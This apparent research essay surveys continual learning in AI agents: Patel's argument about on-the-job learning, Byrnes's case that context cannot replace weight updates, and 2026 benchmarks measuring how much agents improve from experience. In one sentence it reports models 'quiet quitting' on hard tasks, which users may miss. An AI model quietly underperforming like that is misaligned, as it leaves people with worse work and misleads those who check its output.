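| Test-time training | Before reading a batch of scanned invoices, the model trains briefly on the scans themselves, perhaps by predicting hidden parts of them | The system keeps the result after the batch |
| Online learning | The agent updates after each invoice, before it sees the next | The agent also keeps useful older lessons |
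| Periodic retraining on usage logs | The developer trains a new model each month on records from many firms | The logs contain lessons that improve later work |

Patel used some of these terms interchangeably. In June 2025 he wrote of "continual learning (or test time training - whatever you want to call it)", and elsewhere in the same essay he wrote of online learning. This hardly weakens his argument, but it makes research results easy to misread. For example, a paper could report excellent results for test-time training with a system that, at the end of each document, discards everything it has learned.

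An AI can be sample-efficient or generalise well without learning continually. Language models train on trillions of tokens in pretraining, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, so their sample efficiency at that stage is poor by human standards. But the same model may learn a rule from one example within a session, then lose it when the session ends.

If an agent generalises well and learns to use code 6200 for a delivery of flour, it will also use the code for a delivery of ovens. A model with fixed weights and no notes could do the same if its instructions explained the code well. An agent that learns continually might instead memorise the flour mill's name and get the ovens wrong. Better memory therefore wouldn't necessarily fix the poor generalisation that Sutskever complained about on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

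Recursive self-improvement means getting better at improving. If the agent learns to save the bookkeeper's reasons as well as her rules, its later notes will be better, so U itself has in effect changed. Learning one more invoice code doesn't change U. A model can also contribute to recursive self-improvement without continual learning, and this case matters more for AI research. For example, it might find a better way to train its successor, then forget the whole project when the session ends.

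### Hard cases

**A notes file that the agent rewrites** counts as long as the notes improve later work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* illustrates how long this method might work with a model that has a context window of a million tokens, does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. If each task needs half of the window, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. In the equation, the developer has replaced θ, while *s* has carried over to the new model. The learner here is the whole agent, which continues when its model is replaced.

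Suppose a qualified bookkeeper cannot form new memories and does not improve with practice, but keeps a diary. Each morning she reads that the bakeries' delivery charges go under 6200, and she enters them correctly. She and the diary together have learned this, although she alone has not. If the agent with a notes file is a continual learner, so is this pair. She could probably handle invoices for many clients, but she would struggle to learn the saxophone. Her reading would also take longer each month as the diary grew, whereas a model can read a long diary in seconds. Apart from that difference in speed, reasons to doubt that she could hold a job also apply to the agent.

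**A session that lasts six months.** In-context learning normally fails the condition because its lessons disappear when the session ends. But a lesson only has to last as long as it is useful, so in-context learning meets the condition if the session lasts as long as the job. At 30,000 tokens a day, a six-month session would reach about 5.4 million tokens, several times what Claude Code's largest context window holds. If the harness summarises older material to make room, the agent is relying on notes again. The firm would also have to save a copy of the session to start a second agent with the same experience.

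*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that training a new model each month on everyone's logs would make models better at coding but would not let them fully automate jobs. It distinguishes a model's general understanding of how the world works from its knowledge of the present situation, and says that monthly training improves only the first. The next model might be better at bookkeeping in general and still not know that the bakeries are disputing an invoice from March.

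This is a good objection to monthly training as a substitute for an employee's experience, but it doesn't show that no learning has happened. If we count the developer's training process as part of the learner, use has produced a lasting change. The developer can also train more or less often. Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, described a gradual transition in *AI 2027* from weekly to daily training, with more and more of the data coming from real work. More frequent training would shorten the delay, but the bakeries' few hundred invoices would still be a tiny part of the data.

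An agent that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person is a continual learner, though a very inefficient one. The bookkeeper's trainee learns the delivery rule from one correction, and the agent needs 1,000. If the bakeries receive 40 such invoices a month, the agent will learn the rule in a little over two years.

If the developer pools records from 5,000 similar clients, the agent gets 200,000 such invoices a month and within a day can learn a rule that all the clients share. Greenblatt expected AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency partly in this way, by training on far more data than any person sees and then using the result everywhere. Pooling doesn't help, however, with a rule that only the bakeries have.

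### The weak and the strict standard

All five cases can meet the weak standard, which requires only lasting improvement from use without serious loss of earlier abilities. Patel's forecast for 2032 used a much stricter standard, human-level on-the-job learning. The agent that needs 1,000 corrections fails this standard because it learns too slowly. To learn as easily and organically as a person, the AI must pick things up from ordinary remarks and its own mistakes, without an engineer building a training loop for each task. It must also do this in any office job, including those where nobody can write the rules down. An agent that fails any one of these requirements can still be a continual learner.

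Patel's argument about workers needs the strict standard. Its second step, that language models don't improve through use as workers do, is a claim about degree. Patel accepted in June 2025 that users could keep adjusting a model's instructions, but said the results were not "anything even close to" what human employees achieve. If the claim were that models show no lasting improvement at all, a notes file that produced any would refute it.

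An agent that falls short of the strict standard may still be able to do a particular job. Suppose an agent takes three months to learn what a new bookkeeper learns in one, but costs a twentieth as much. It fails Patel's test, but an accounting firm may still prefer it. The strict standard also asks for *any* white-collar work, while broad economic automation needs only most of it. To conclude that AI can't replace most workers because it doesn't learn as well as people, Patel also has to show that most jobs need learning close to the human level.

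Participants in the debate often blur the two standards. Mowshowitz opened his reply to Patel by asking how far AI progress would depend on "some form of continual learning". Notes might well count as some form of it, and progress could depend on them without depending on anything like human learning. Patel's June essay is similarly ambiguous. He predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once developers solved continual learning, but also expected a broken early version to come first. Both could happen if most of the value comes only near the human level, but there may be no jump if value rises steadily as learning improves.

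Patel drew the distinction more clearly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which compares continual learning with in-context learning. Developers were still improving in-context learning five years after GPT-3. He expected continual learning to improve just as gradually, rather than be solved on a single day.

Continual learning can therefore be "solved" by one standard and not by the other. Suppose a company releases an agent that keeps every correction and never loses an old skill. The bakeries' bookkeeper never has to mention code 6200 again, so she agrees that the problem is solved. Patel tries the same agent as a video editor. After six months it follows 400 rules about his show but still can't tell which pauses are funny. The same could happen even if Sutton is right that catastrophic forgetting is curable, because an agent that forgets nothing may still learn very slowly.

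By Patel's account, AI had not met the strict standard by late 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor. That remark alone doesn't show that GPT-6 fails as an editor because it can't learn, since it might instead follow video poorly or make mistakes with the editing software.

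## Whether notes and long context can replace learning

An agent with fixed weights can improve from month to month only if its harness gives it better text to read. The bakeries' invoice agent improved this way with one line about code 6200. Some people expect this method, with longer context windows and better notes, to give agents nearly everything an employee gains from experience. Others think part of that can only be stored in weights.

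### How a lesson reaches the next session

Code 6200 was an easy lesson. Suppose that in March the same agent prepares the bakeries' monthly accounts and reports an unusually large profit. The bookkeeper finds that the flour mill sends its invoices a month late, so the accounts include March's bread sales but not March's flour. For the agent to get April right, four things have to happen:

1. Before the session ends, the model writes down what it learned.
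2. The harness stores the note.
3. In April, the harness or the model finds the note among everything else it has saved.
4. The model reads the note in a fresh context window and applies it to April's accounts.

The model might write "add £4,000 for flour in March", which records the correction without the reason and is no use in April. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains why good notes are hard to write. The model has to separate what it learned in the session, which a fresh copy wouldn't know, from what was already in its weights. Then it has to guess how the copy will respond to the notes.

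A stored note can also go out of date. If the mill starts billing promptly in June and nobody deletes the note, the agent will count June's flour twice.

If April's invoice comes from "Hartley & Sons" but the note says only "the mill", a keyword search for the supplier's name won't find the note. Retrieving roughly relevant text may not help either. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received textbook passages while solving mathematics problems, with the same number of tokens in each condition. Random passages from the right book, or nearby passages from the same chapter, sometimes left scores unchanged or lowered them. Selected propositions worked better, and adding questions and answers about gaps in the proofs raised the average by another 1.84 points.

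The model can also search a long text itself. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* described Recursive Language Models, a method that keeps the text outside the context window. The model writes small programs to search the text and calls copies of itself to read the pieces. With GPT-5, this method improved results on long texts at about the same median cost but took several times as long.

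At the last step, the model can give a note too much weight or too little. Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up notes in conversations where they don't belong, according to *Prosaic Continual Learning*. Petty et al. (2026) tested models on tasks whose rules appear only in the context window, and reported "quiet quitting" on the hard ones. Users may not notice this unless they inspect the full output.

If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the lesson would reach April's accounts only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But failures at all four steps are failures of skill, and better models may make fewer of them.

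### Imitating someone who learns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that longer context and better notes address the wrong problem. They help a model keep track of information, such as which supplier bills late, but a person who spends twenty years in a field also forms new concepts and uses them to form others. Byrnes didn't think any system of notes could replace the years that turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, or that any context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

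Language models get much of their ability by predicting what people write, so perhaps they could pick up how people learn in the same way. Byrnes tested this idea with a thought experiment about a simpler learner, the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learns Atari games by trial and error. In it, a deep Q network learns Breakout over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, trains on the record of this until it can predict each move. Then its weights are frozen and it plays by itself. Byrnes asked whether the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original program would, and find strategies it had never seen.

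An ideal imitator could reproduce the deep Q network's learning. It would consider every possible computer program as an explanation of the network's moves, including the network's own learning procedure, and would eventually settle on that one. But this takes unlimited computing power. Training a real transformer can only find the transformer that comes closest. Its weights are then fixed, so it must reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. Byrnes concluded that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

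A language model might imitate how Joe writes today, or how he would write after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the month of learning in between. Byrnes accepted that a model might imitate a very short stretch of learning, because von Oswald and colleagues had shown in 2022 that in-context learning can reproduce a few weight updates. He thought a sealed data centre of language models might match a sealed group of human geniuses for a minute or so, but not for a century.

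One commenter observed that companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which isn't imitation. Byrnes replied that he thought his argument applied no matter how the weights were trained, because a frozen network would still have to do in its activations what another algorithm does by changing its weights.

Another commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered a counterexample, a network that had trained on records of another program's learning and then improved quickly at control tasks. Byrnes replied that if you watch a friend take an hour to beat a boss in a video game, and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat that boss, not how to learn. He proposed stopping the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best play and seeing whether the student goes past that point. Glazgogabgolab conceded having misread the graph that seemed to show a student doing so.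 A third commenter had built a small network that imitated a learner on a gambling problem for 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning up to step 100. This is mild evidence against Byrnes, though the problem is far simpler than Breakout.

Someone also objected that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out models doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which includes getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this doesn't involve learning, because a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but then a good deal of office work may not need learning in his sense either, which makes his claim less relevant to employers.

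### The linear algebra textbook

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a body of text, then train a model from scratch on what remains. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes predicted that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

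His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. A textbook might state that a row operation on a matrix is the same as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. A reader who knows none of these terms can't understand the sentence, and looking one up leads to a definition full of other unfamiliar terms. A student gets past this by changing as she reads. After some weeks she partly understands what the sentence describes, and she can use it to understand more. Her notes help her because she has changed, and on the first day she would have found them as hard to follow as the textbook.

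The model has no such weeks. To produce each token, it runs the text through its layers once, in what engineers call a forward pass. At every layer, each position in the text combines what it has worked out so far with what earlier positions had worked out by the same stage:

h(*t*, *l*) = F*ₗ*( h(1, *l* − 1), …, h(*t*, *l* − 1) )

Here h(*t*, *l*) is the set of activations for the *t*-th token after layer *l*, and F*ₗ* is the fixed calculation that layer *l* carries out. Because results never move from a later layer back to an earlier one, the calculation for token 72 at layer 4 can use token 12's activations from layer 3 but not those from layer 7.

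A forward pass has a fixed serial depth, which is the number of steps that can each build on the one before. In a network with 40 layers, it is 40. Each layer can do a lot in parallel, but a model has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If each unfamiliar idea takes several layers to work out, the model soon runs out of layers. A model trained on linear algebra already has these ideas in its weights and can recognise them in the first few layers.

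After the model produces a token, the next pass starts at the first layer with the same weights. Byrnes argues that the model therefore has to process the unfamiliar concepts from scratch for every new token.

### The replies, and what is still in dispute

The main reply came from a commenter, Alex, who agreed that the models of the time would fail the test but thought that scaling up the same methods might produce models that passed. Alex's first point was that a model can feed each token it writes back in as input, so its number of layers doesn't limit how many steps it can take in series. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can take up to 40,000 steps in series.

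Another participant noted a limitation, since only the chosen token is passed back to the first layer. If the model picks from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries at most 16 bits, whereas the activations that produced it are thousands of numbers. A student doesn't have to compress Monday's progress this much to keep it on Tuesday.

Alex's second point was that the key-value cache also stores the model's activations for everything it has read. A model could write a clear account of what a matrix is, and the cached activations at the end of that account might represent the concept well enough for the model to use in later passages. Alex argued that new weights and new cache contents don't differ much in principle in how they affect the next token.

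In some designs the likeness is close. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, contrast the usual cache, which grows with every token, with a variant called linear attention, which keeps a table of fixed size:

S*ₜ* = S*ₜ*₋₁ + v*ₜ* ⊗ k*ₜ*,  y*ₜ* = S*ₜ* q*ₜ*

The model stores the content vₜ under a key kₜ by adding their outer product (⊗) to the table S, and it retrieves yₜ with a query qₜ. After two tokens, a query with the first key returns v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁). If the keys are at right angles, k₂·k₁ is zero and the query returns only the first memory. If they overlap, the result also includes some of the second. The table therefore behaves like weights and can forget in the same way.

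Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes using gradient descent to directly train a compact cache that stands in for a long document. This shows that a cache can hold the results of training, but it supports Byrnes's position about as much as Alex's, because the improvement came from running a learning algorithm rather than from reading.

Byrnes gave much the same answer to both points. The model's own reasoning adds more text to the context window, which is like making the textbook longer. The books presumably already explain that a matrix can represent a transformation of space. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single forward pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

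Alex still thought that such a text might exist for some model of the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, perhaps with analogies that no human reader would need. The model could write several and let later passes use whichever worked. It could also learn to notice when it hadn't understood something and look for a better account. Alex expected this to be messy and inefficient, but pointed out that people developed linear algebra that way too. (Alex also doubted that automating AI research requires learning this deep.)

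Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing because people go through an enormous number of successive changes when they learn a field. But they wondered whether letting a network's first layer take input from its last might change this. The weights might then only need to contain a method of learning, and the understanding could happen in the activations.

The premise still in dispute is that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model new to the subject. Alex agreed that this would settle the matter if true. Alex thought it was false, but was a little less confident of that by the end of the exchange.

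A model could multiply two matrices without understanding matrix multiplication by following the book's instructions one number at a time, since each step is ordinary arithmetic. Byrnes granted that, in this trivial sense, a model can compute anything by writing out the steps. So the argument about depth gives a reason to expect that working from unfamiliar concepts in context will be slow and error-prone, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible. Finding out how slow it is would take experiments.

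### Models that have never heard of something

Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. Some researchers have since trained models on restricted text, which comes close.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. No text from that period explains how to program a digital computer. The researchers compared each of a series of such models, which varied in size and amount of training, with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. They gave both models a standard test of writing short Python programs, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context window as examples and 100 attempts at each problem.

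The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training. Their correct answers were all either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. For the best answer, the model was shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions.

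The result fits Byrnes's prediction, but it's a weak test of it. The model had examples but no textbook. *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a page for the released model, gives its context window as 2,048 tokens, or perhaps four pages, so a textbook wouldn't have fit. Errors in scanned books also slow its learning. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text got only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Some later text also slipped into the training data, since the model has information about the United Nations, but leaks of that kind should make it look better at programming.

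In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted the training text by school level instead of by date. They filtered a collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on those tokens. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model described it as a cat with two faces. On mathematics for 13- and 14-year-olds, it solved fewer than half as many problems as a matching model trained on unfiltered text, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

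Li and colleagues then tried to teach the model. Examples in the context window helped with elementary and borderline material, but did little for anything well beyond that. Short further training and reinforcement learning, which change the weights, also helped only a little with the advanced problems, and it made no difference whether the reinforcement learning used elementary questions or harder ones. The limit in this experiment therefore wasn't specific to context, which makes the result weaker evidence for Byrnes. The model may have been too small or too badly prepared to learn the material by either method.

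Changing the weights did make the difference in a smaller study, *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026). It trained networks the size of GPT-2 on sums such as 4 − 6 − 1 − 4 = −7, leaving out every problem with zero as an input or as the answer. The symbol 0 still appeared in training, in answers like 10, but the networks couldn't handle zero as a number when tested. They improved greatly after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had first trained on ordinary English needed about half as many. Leaving out any other digit caused no such trouble. The study didn't test giving the networks an explanation of zero to read, so it shows that training can add the concept but doesn't rule out that reading could too.

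Without any explanation, a model interprets an unfamiliar concept using what it already knows. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Alex's proposal depends on models learning to make more useful analogies than this one.

A better test would use two copies of a much stronger model with a long context window, trained without one subject. One copy would read a textbook on that subject and reason without a time limit, and the other would train on the textbook. If the first copy learned the subject as well as the second, Byrnes would be wrong about text. If both failed, as LittleLearner did, the result would be little evidence about where knowledge has to be stored.

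### The case for better notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights during use, and argues that most of the benefit will come anyway. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes a similar view, comparing continual learning without weight updates to aircraft that fly without flapping their wings, but it also warns that context windows remain limited and the right information is hard to retrieve.

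According to the essay, notes are poor today because writing them is hard and models haven't been smart enough to do it well. It expects more intelligent models to do better, and suggests training them for the job directly. One copy of a model does a task and leaves notes. A fresh copy receives the notes and does another task, then revises them for a third. The developer rewards the whole chain, using a formula that *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives roughly as follows:

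reward = f(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − g(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, *C*)

Each *r* is one copy's score on its task, each *m* is the length of the notes it left, and *C* is the longest context the model can read. The function *f* combines the scores, and *g* is a penalty that keeps the notes short. The essay suggests, as a guess, that about 89% of the later tasks should be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks teach the model when to ignore its notes, which Kimi needed to learn. All this training happens before release.

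The proposal is plausible, but it was untested when the essay appeared. It also needs a score for every task, which is hard to get for work like choosing podcast clips. A model might learn good note-taking habits on work that a program can check and then apply them to work that a program can't. The case for notes in most office jobs depends on how well those habits transfer.

The essay's other argument is about scale. A person can keep about ten things in mind at once and reads perhaps ten words a second, so she has to move what she learns into long-term memory. A model can hold a million tokens and, by the essay's estimate, reads roughly 100,000 words a second, so consulting notes may be closer to remembering for a model than for a person. If the notes grew by 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, they would take 500 days to fill half of a million-token window, and a better model would probably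 have taken over by then.

One commenter on the essay objected that experts don't work from notes, because what they have learned has changed how they see a problem. The commenter argued that an agent relying on notes will eventually reach the same limits as a person relying on notes. The author agreed that deep understanding differs from access to notes, but suspected that people need deep understanding partly because their working memory is so small.

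Another commenter used chess to make the objection more precise. A model can learn the rules of a game from its context window and play, but it can't become as good as the best human players by reading some games, as a person can with a similar amount of material. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and play better next time. That would probably work for a while, but recognising a good position at sight is a tacit skill, like the saxophonist's.

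The same commenter didn't think storage was the obstacle. By their corrected estimate, a company could give a user 85 gigabytes of private, constantly updated memory for about $10 per million tokens, and that much memory has ample room for a skill like chess. But there is no method for filling it with skills instead of things to look up.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen considers whether learning accumulates. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her grasp of the earlier ones. Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at building on earlier learning in this way. Notes, retrieval and compressed caches all help, but no model can fit an unlimited number of them into its context, and he is unsure whether combining them with training would be enough.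 He adds that a model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician and still discover something in it.

A model that understands accounts already knows what a late invoice is, so in the bakeries' case it only has to learn that this mill sends them. Byrnes's argument about depth doesn't apply to that kind of lesson. It applies more to a company whose products, software and private vocabulary have developed together over twenty years, where each term in the documentation depends on five others that appear nowhere on the internet.

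## How much current agents improve with experience

Suppose the bakeries' agent enters 70% of invoices correctly in January and 90% in June. It may have learned from the bookkeeper's corrections, but its developer may also have released a better model in April, or June's invoices may have been easier. Most benchmarks can't separate these explanations because they start a new session for every problem, which erases anything the agent learned from the previous one, and then average the scores. Asawa (2026) pointed out in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a model can score well without learning from experience.

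In 2026, several research groups built tests that measure learning more directly. They found that agents improve with experience, but usually by a modest amount, and some get worse.

### Separating learning from ability

The simplest method is to run the same agent twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run it keeps everything from the earlier tasks, and in the other it starts each task afresh. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two scores the gain. For task *t*, with *r* as the score:

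g*ₜ* = r*ₜ*(history) − r*ₜ*(fresh)

If a task is easy for this model, it is easy in both runs, so the difference reflects only what the agent kept. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = ( R(history) − R(fresh) ) / ( R(max) − R(fresh) )

Here R is the average score over the sequence, and R(max) is the highest average possible.

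In one of the benchmark's tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, whose tables and columns have cryptic names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused. Suppose one agent needs nine queries from a fresh start and six with its history. Its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. If the maximum score is 1, that is a third of the 0.6 it could have gained. A second agent that needs three queries either way scores 0.8, so it is the better choice for this job even though its gain is zero.

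The gain is informative only if the tasks contain something the model didn't already know. Asawa and colleagues therefore hid a pattern in each sequence, such as the database's naming scheme, and had two or three experts in the field check that the work was realistic and that experience should help. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude Opus 5.5 applies facts from earlier conversations. The test uses a fact only if the model acted on it in fewer than 20% of attempts with an empty memory.

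The result also depends on how the tasks are related. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence across coding, research and language tasks. In controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, which naive sequences don't guarantee. The controlled sequences showed clear differences in how well memory designs picked up new things, but the naive ones mostly didn't. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. A low gain can therefore mean that the agent failed to learn or that there was little to reuse. A high gain on a controlled sequence may overstate how much the agent would improve in ordinary work, where nobody has arranged for tasks to overlap.

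Notes can also affect an agent apart from the lessons in them, for example by making its input longer. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents irrelevant memories as a control. One agent solved 63.7% of tasks with these memories and 67.1% with memory off. Another solved 54.3% with them and 55.0% with memory off. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Full histories and dedicated memory systems

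Continual Learning Bench covers software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Asawa and colleagues tested several ways of keeping experience. The plainest leaves the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. In the notepad system, the model keeps rewriting a page of notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each task. They also ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in one continuing conversation, with compaction. These are the normalized gains for three of the models, in percent:

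| How the agent keeps experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9 | 14.6 | not tested |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2 | not tested |
| Notepad | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6 | not tested |

The best result, 25.4%, came from leaving the history in context. ACE cost $62.80 per run with GPT-5.4, more than three times as much as this plain method, and gained less than half as much. This fits the earlier concern that whoever writes notes must choose what to keep before knowing what later work will need. But Mem0 matched the plain method's gain with GPT-5.4, though its overall score was lower, and the notepad did slightly better than the plain method with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sequences also had only tens of tasks, so the plain method seldom faced a history too long to read,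 which is the problem notes are meant to solve.

The average of 25.4% covers large differences between fields. With its history in context, Sonnet 4.6 improved most at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all at poker, disease studies or work on a codebase. In the database test, much of its gain came from avoiding the failures that often left the fresh agent with a score of zero. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep wrong early beliefs after feedback contradicted them. When a task's conditions changed, GPT-5.4 with its full history did almost no better on the first attempt than a fresh copy. Nearly all its gain came from further practice under the new conditions.

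Few of these studies measure people on the same tasks, so the results are hard to compare with Patel's standard. An analyst who spent a day with the database might capture 30% of the available improvement or 90%. If it were 30%, the best agents would already learn this kind of work almost as well as people do.

Newer memory systems have also had mixed results. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) presents a system that builds up procedures from experience, then freezes them for tests on new simulated household and shopping tasks. The paper reports gains of 7.0 and 7.5 points over using no memory. With GPT-6 Luna, however, a rival method called ReasoningBank did worse than no memory on both kinds of task. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models in three harnesses and found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. A memory system that helps one model may therefore not help another.

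### Five levels of professional work

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) are closer to office work. Each of the 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then uses that list to explain a faulty counter. At the third level it adapts a fix to the old design, then it prepares a security review and a notice for customers. A grading program checks about 27 items per level, and the agent must satisfy all of them to pass.

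The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). The 47.7% figure counts levels that the agent never reached as failures. Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. It attempted 378 levels in total and passed 286 of them, about 76%.

Opus 5's pass rates at different levels are weak evidence about whether it learns within a task. It passed 68 of the 103 second levels it attempted (66%) and 28 of the 40 fifth levels (70%). Learning might raise the rate from level to level, but other things also affect it. Later levels have longer checklists, which should lower the rate, and the agent reaches them only on tasks that suit it, which should raise it. A strong model that learned nothing could also get the same results by reading its earlier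 files and solving each level well.

The 17 configurations ran the exam once with a single submission per level, and again with feedback and one revision after a failure. The median gain in the second run was 5.3 points. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and went from 8 completed tasks to 23, while one configuration, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness, got slightly worse. The second run also allowed another attempt, and an agent may correct a mistake without remembering the lesson for the next level, so these aren't gains as Continual Learning Bench uses the term.

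The harness affected scores more than the feedback did. Six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw, with feedback in both cases. The difference may come partly from better memory and partly from better handling of tools. To measure how much the agents learned, researchers would have to compare these scores with runs in which each agent's memory is cleared before every task, which the paper recommends as a separate experiment. Until someone runs it, the exam is better evidence about whether agents can finish long professional projects than about how fast they learn.

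### Repeated tasks, new subjects and changed facts

The largest improvements came when agents repeated a problem after being told the answer. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models with fixed weights 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules among about 700 policy documents, and a program checked the customer's records at the end. Each agent did every task four times, with a simulated customer who varied the conversation, and learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. In one version of the experiment, it also received the correct actions after a failure. It then wrote itself a rule for next time.

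Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections, and it solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

An employer would value this, since customers ask for the same things repeatedly. But the learning was limited, because a correction helped with the task it came from and had no visible effect on the others. Every task ran once before any ran a second time, so by the end of the first round the agent had notes from dozens of other tasks, yet its first-round results were about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. The feedback was also always right, whereas a busy supervisor would sometimes make mistakes. All three authors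 work for the company that makes the memory system.

Models benefited from each other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 23.7% in its fourth round with its own. Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes, even though Mistral was a much weaker model. Agents could therefore make up for some slow learning by sharing notes.

Another difficulty is that different kinds of change call for different responses. If the bakeries ask their agent to take on payroll, it has to learn a new subject without forgetting how to enter invoices. If the sales tax rate changes, the agent has to replace one fact and leave related ones alone. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods on both kinds of change, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a small model.

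In the test on new subjects, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA, a method that improves the model's instructions by trial and error, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. In the test on changed facts, the model had to keep up with four monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the new facts better than any other method, but its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the eight methods, some of which change the model's weights, did well in every test.

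A stronger model might edit its instructions more carefully, so these results are better evidence of where problems may arise than of how severe they are in current products. Written lessons did help a larger model, Qwen-32B, with linked tasks in a simulated email account. It completed 46.5% of three-step sequences with a playbook and 32.4% without one.

### Newer models and longer sessions

Two studies from November 2026 compared agents with and without their history on longer or harder work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents short sequences of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or road traffic. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution, and was scored on that solution and on how quickly it found good ones.

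Their speed measure averages the best score so far over the whole half hour. If one agent reaches 80 after three minutes and another after fifteen, and neither improves further, the first gets 72 and the second 40, although their final solutions are equally good. The changes below, on a scale of 100 points, are the effect of keeping the history:

| Model | Final score from a fresh start | Change in final score | Change in speed measure |
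|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |

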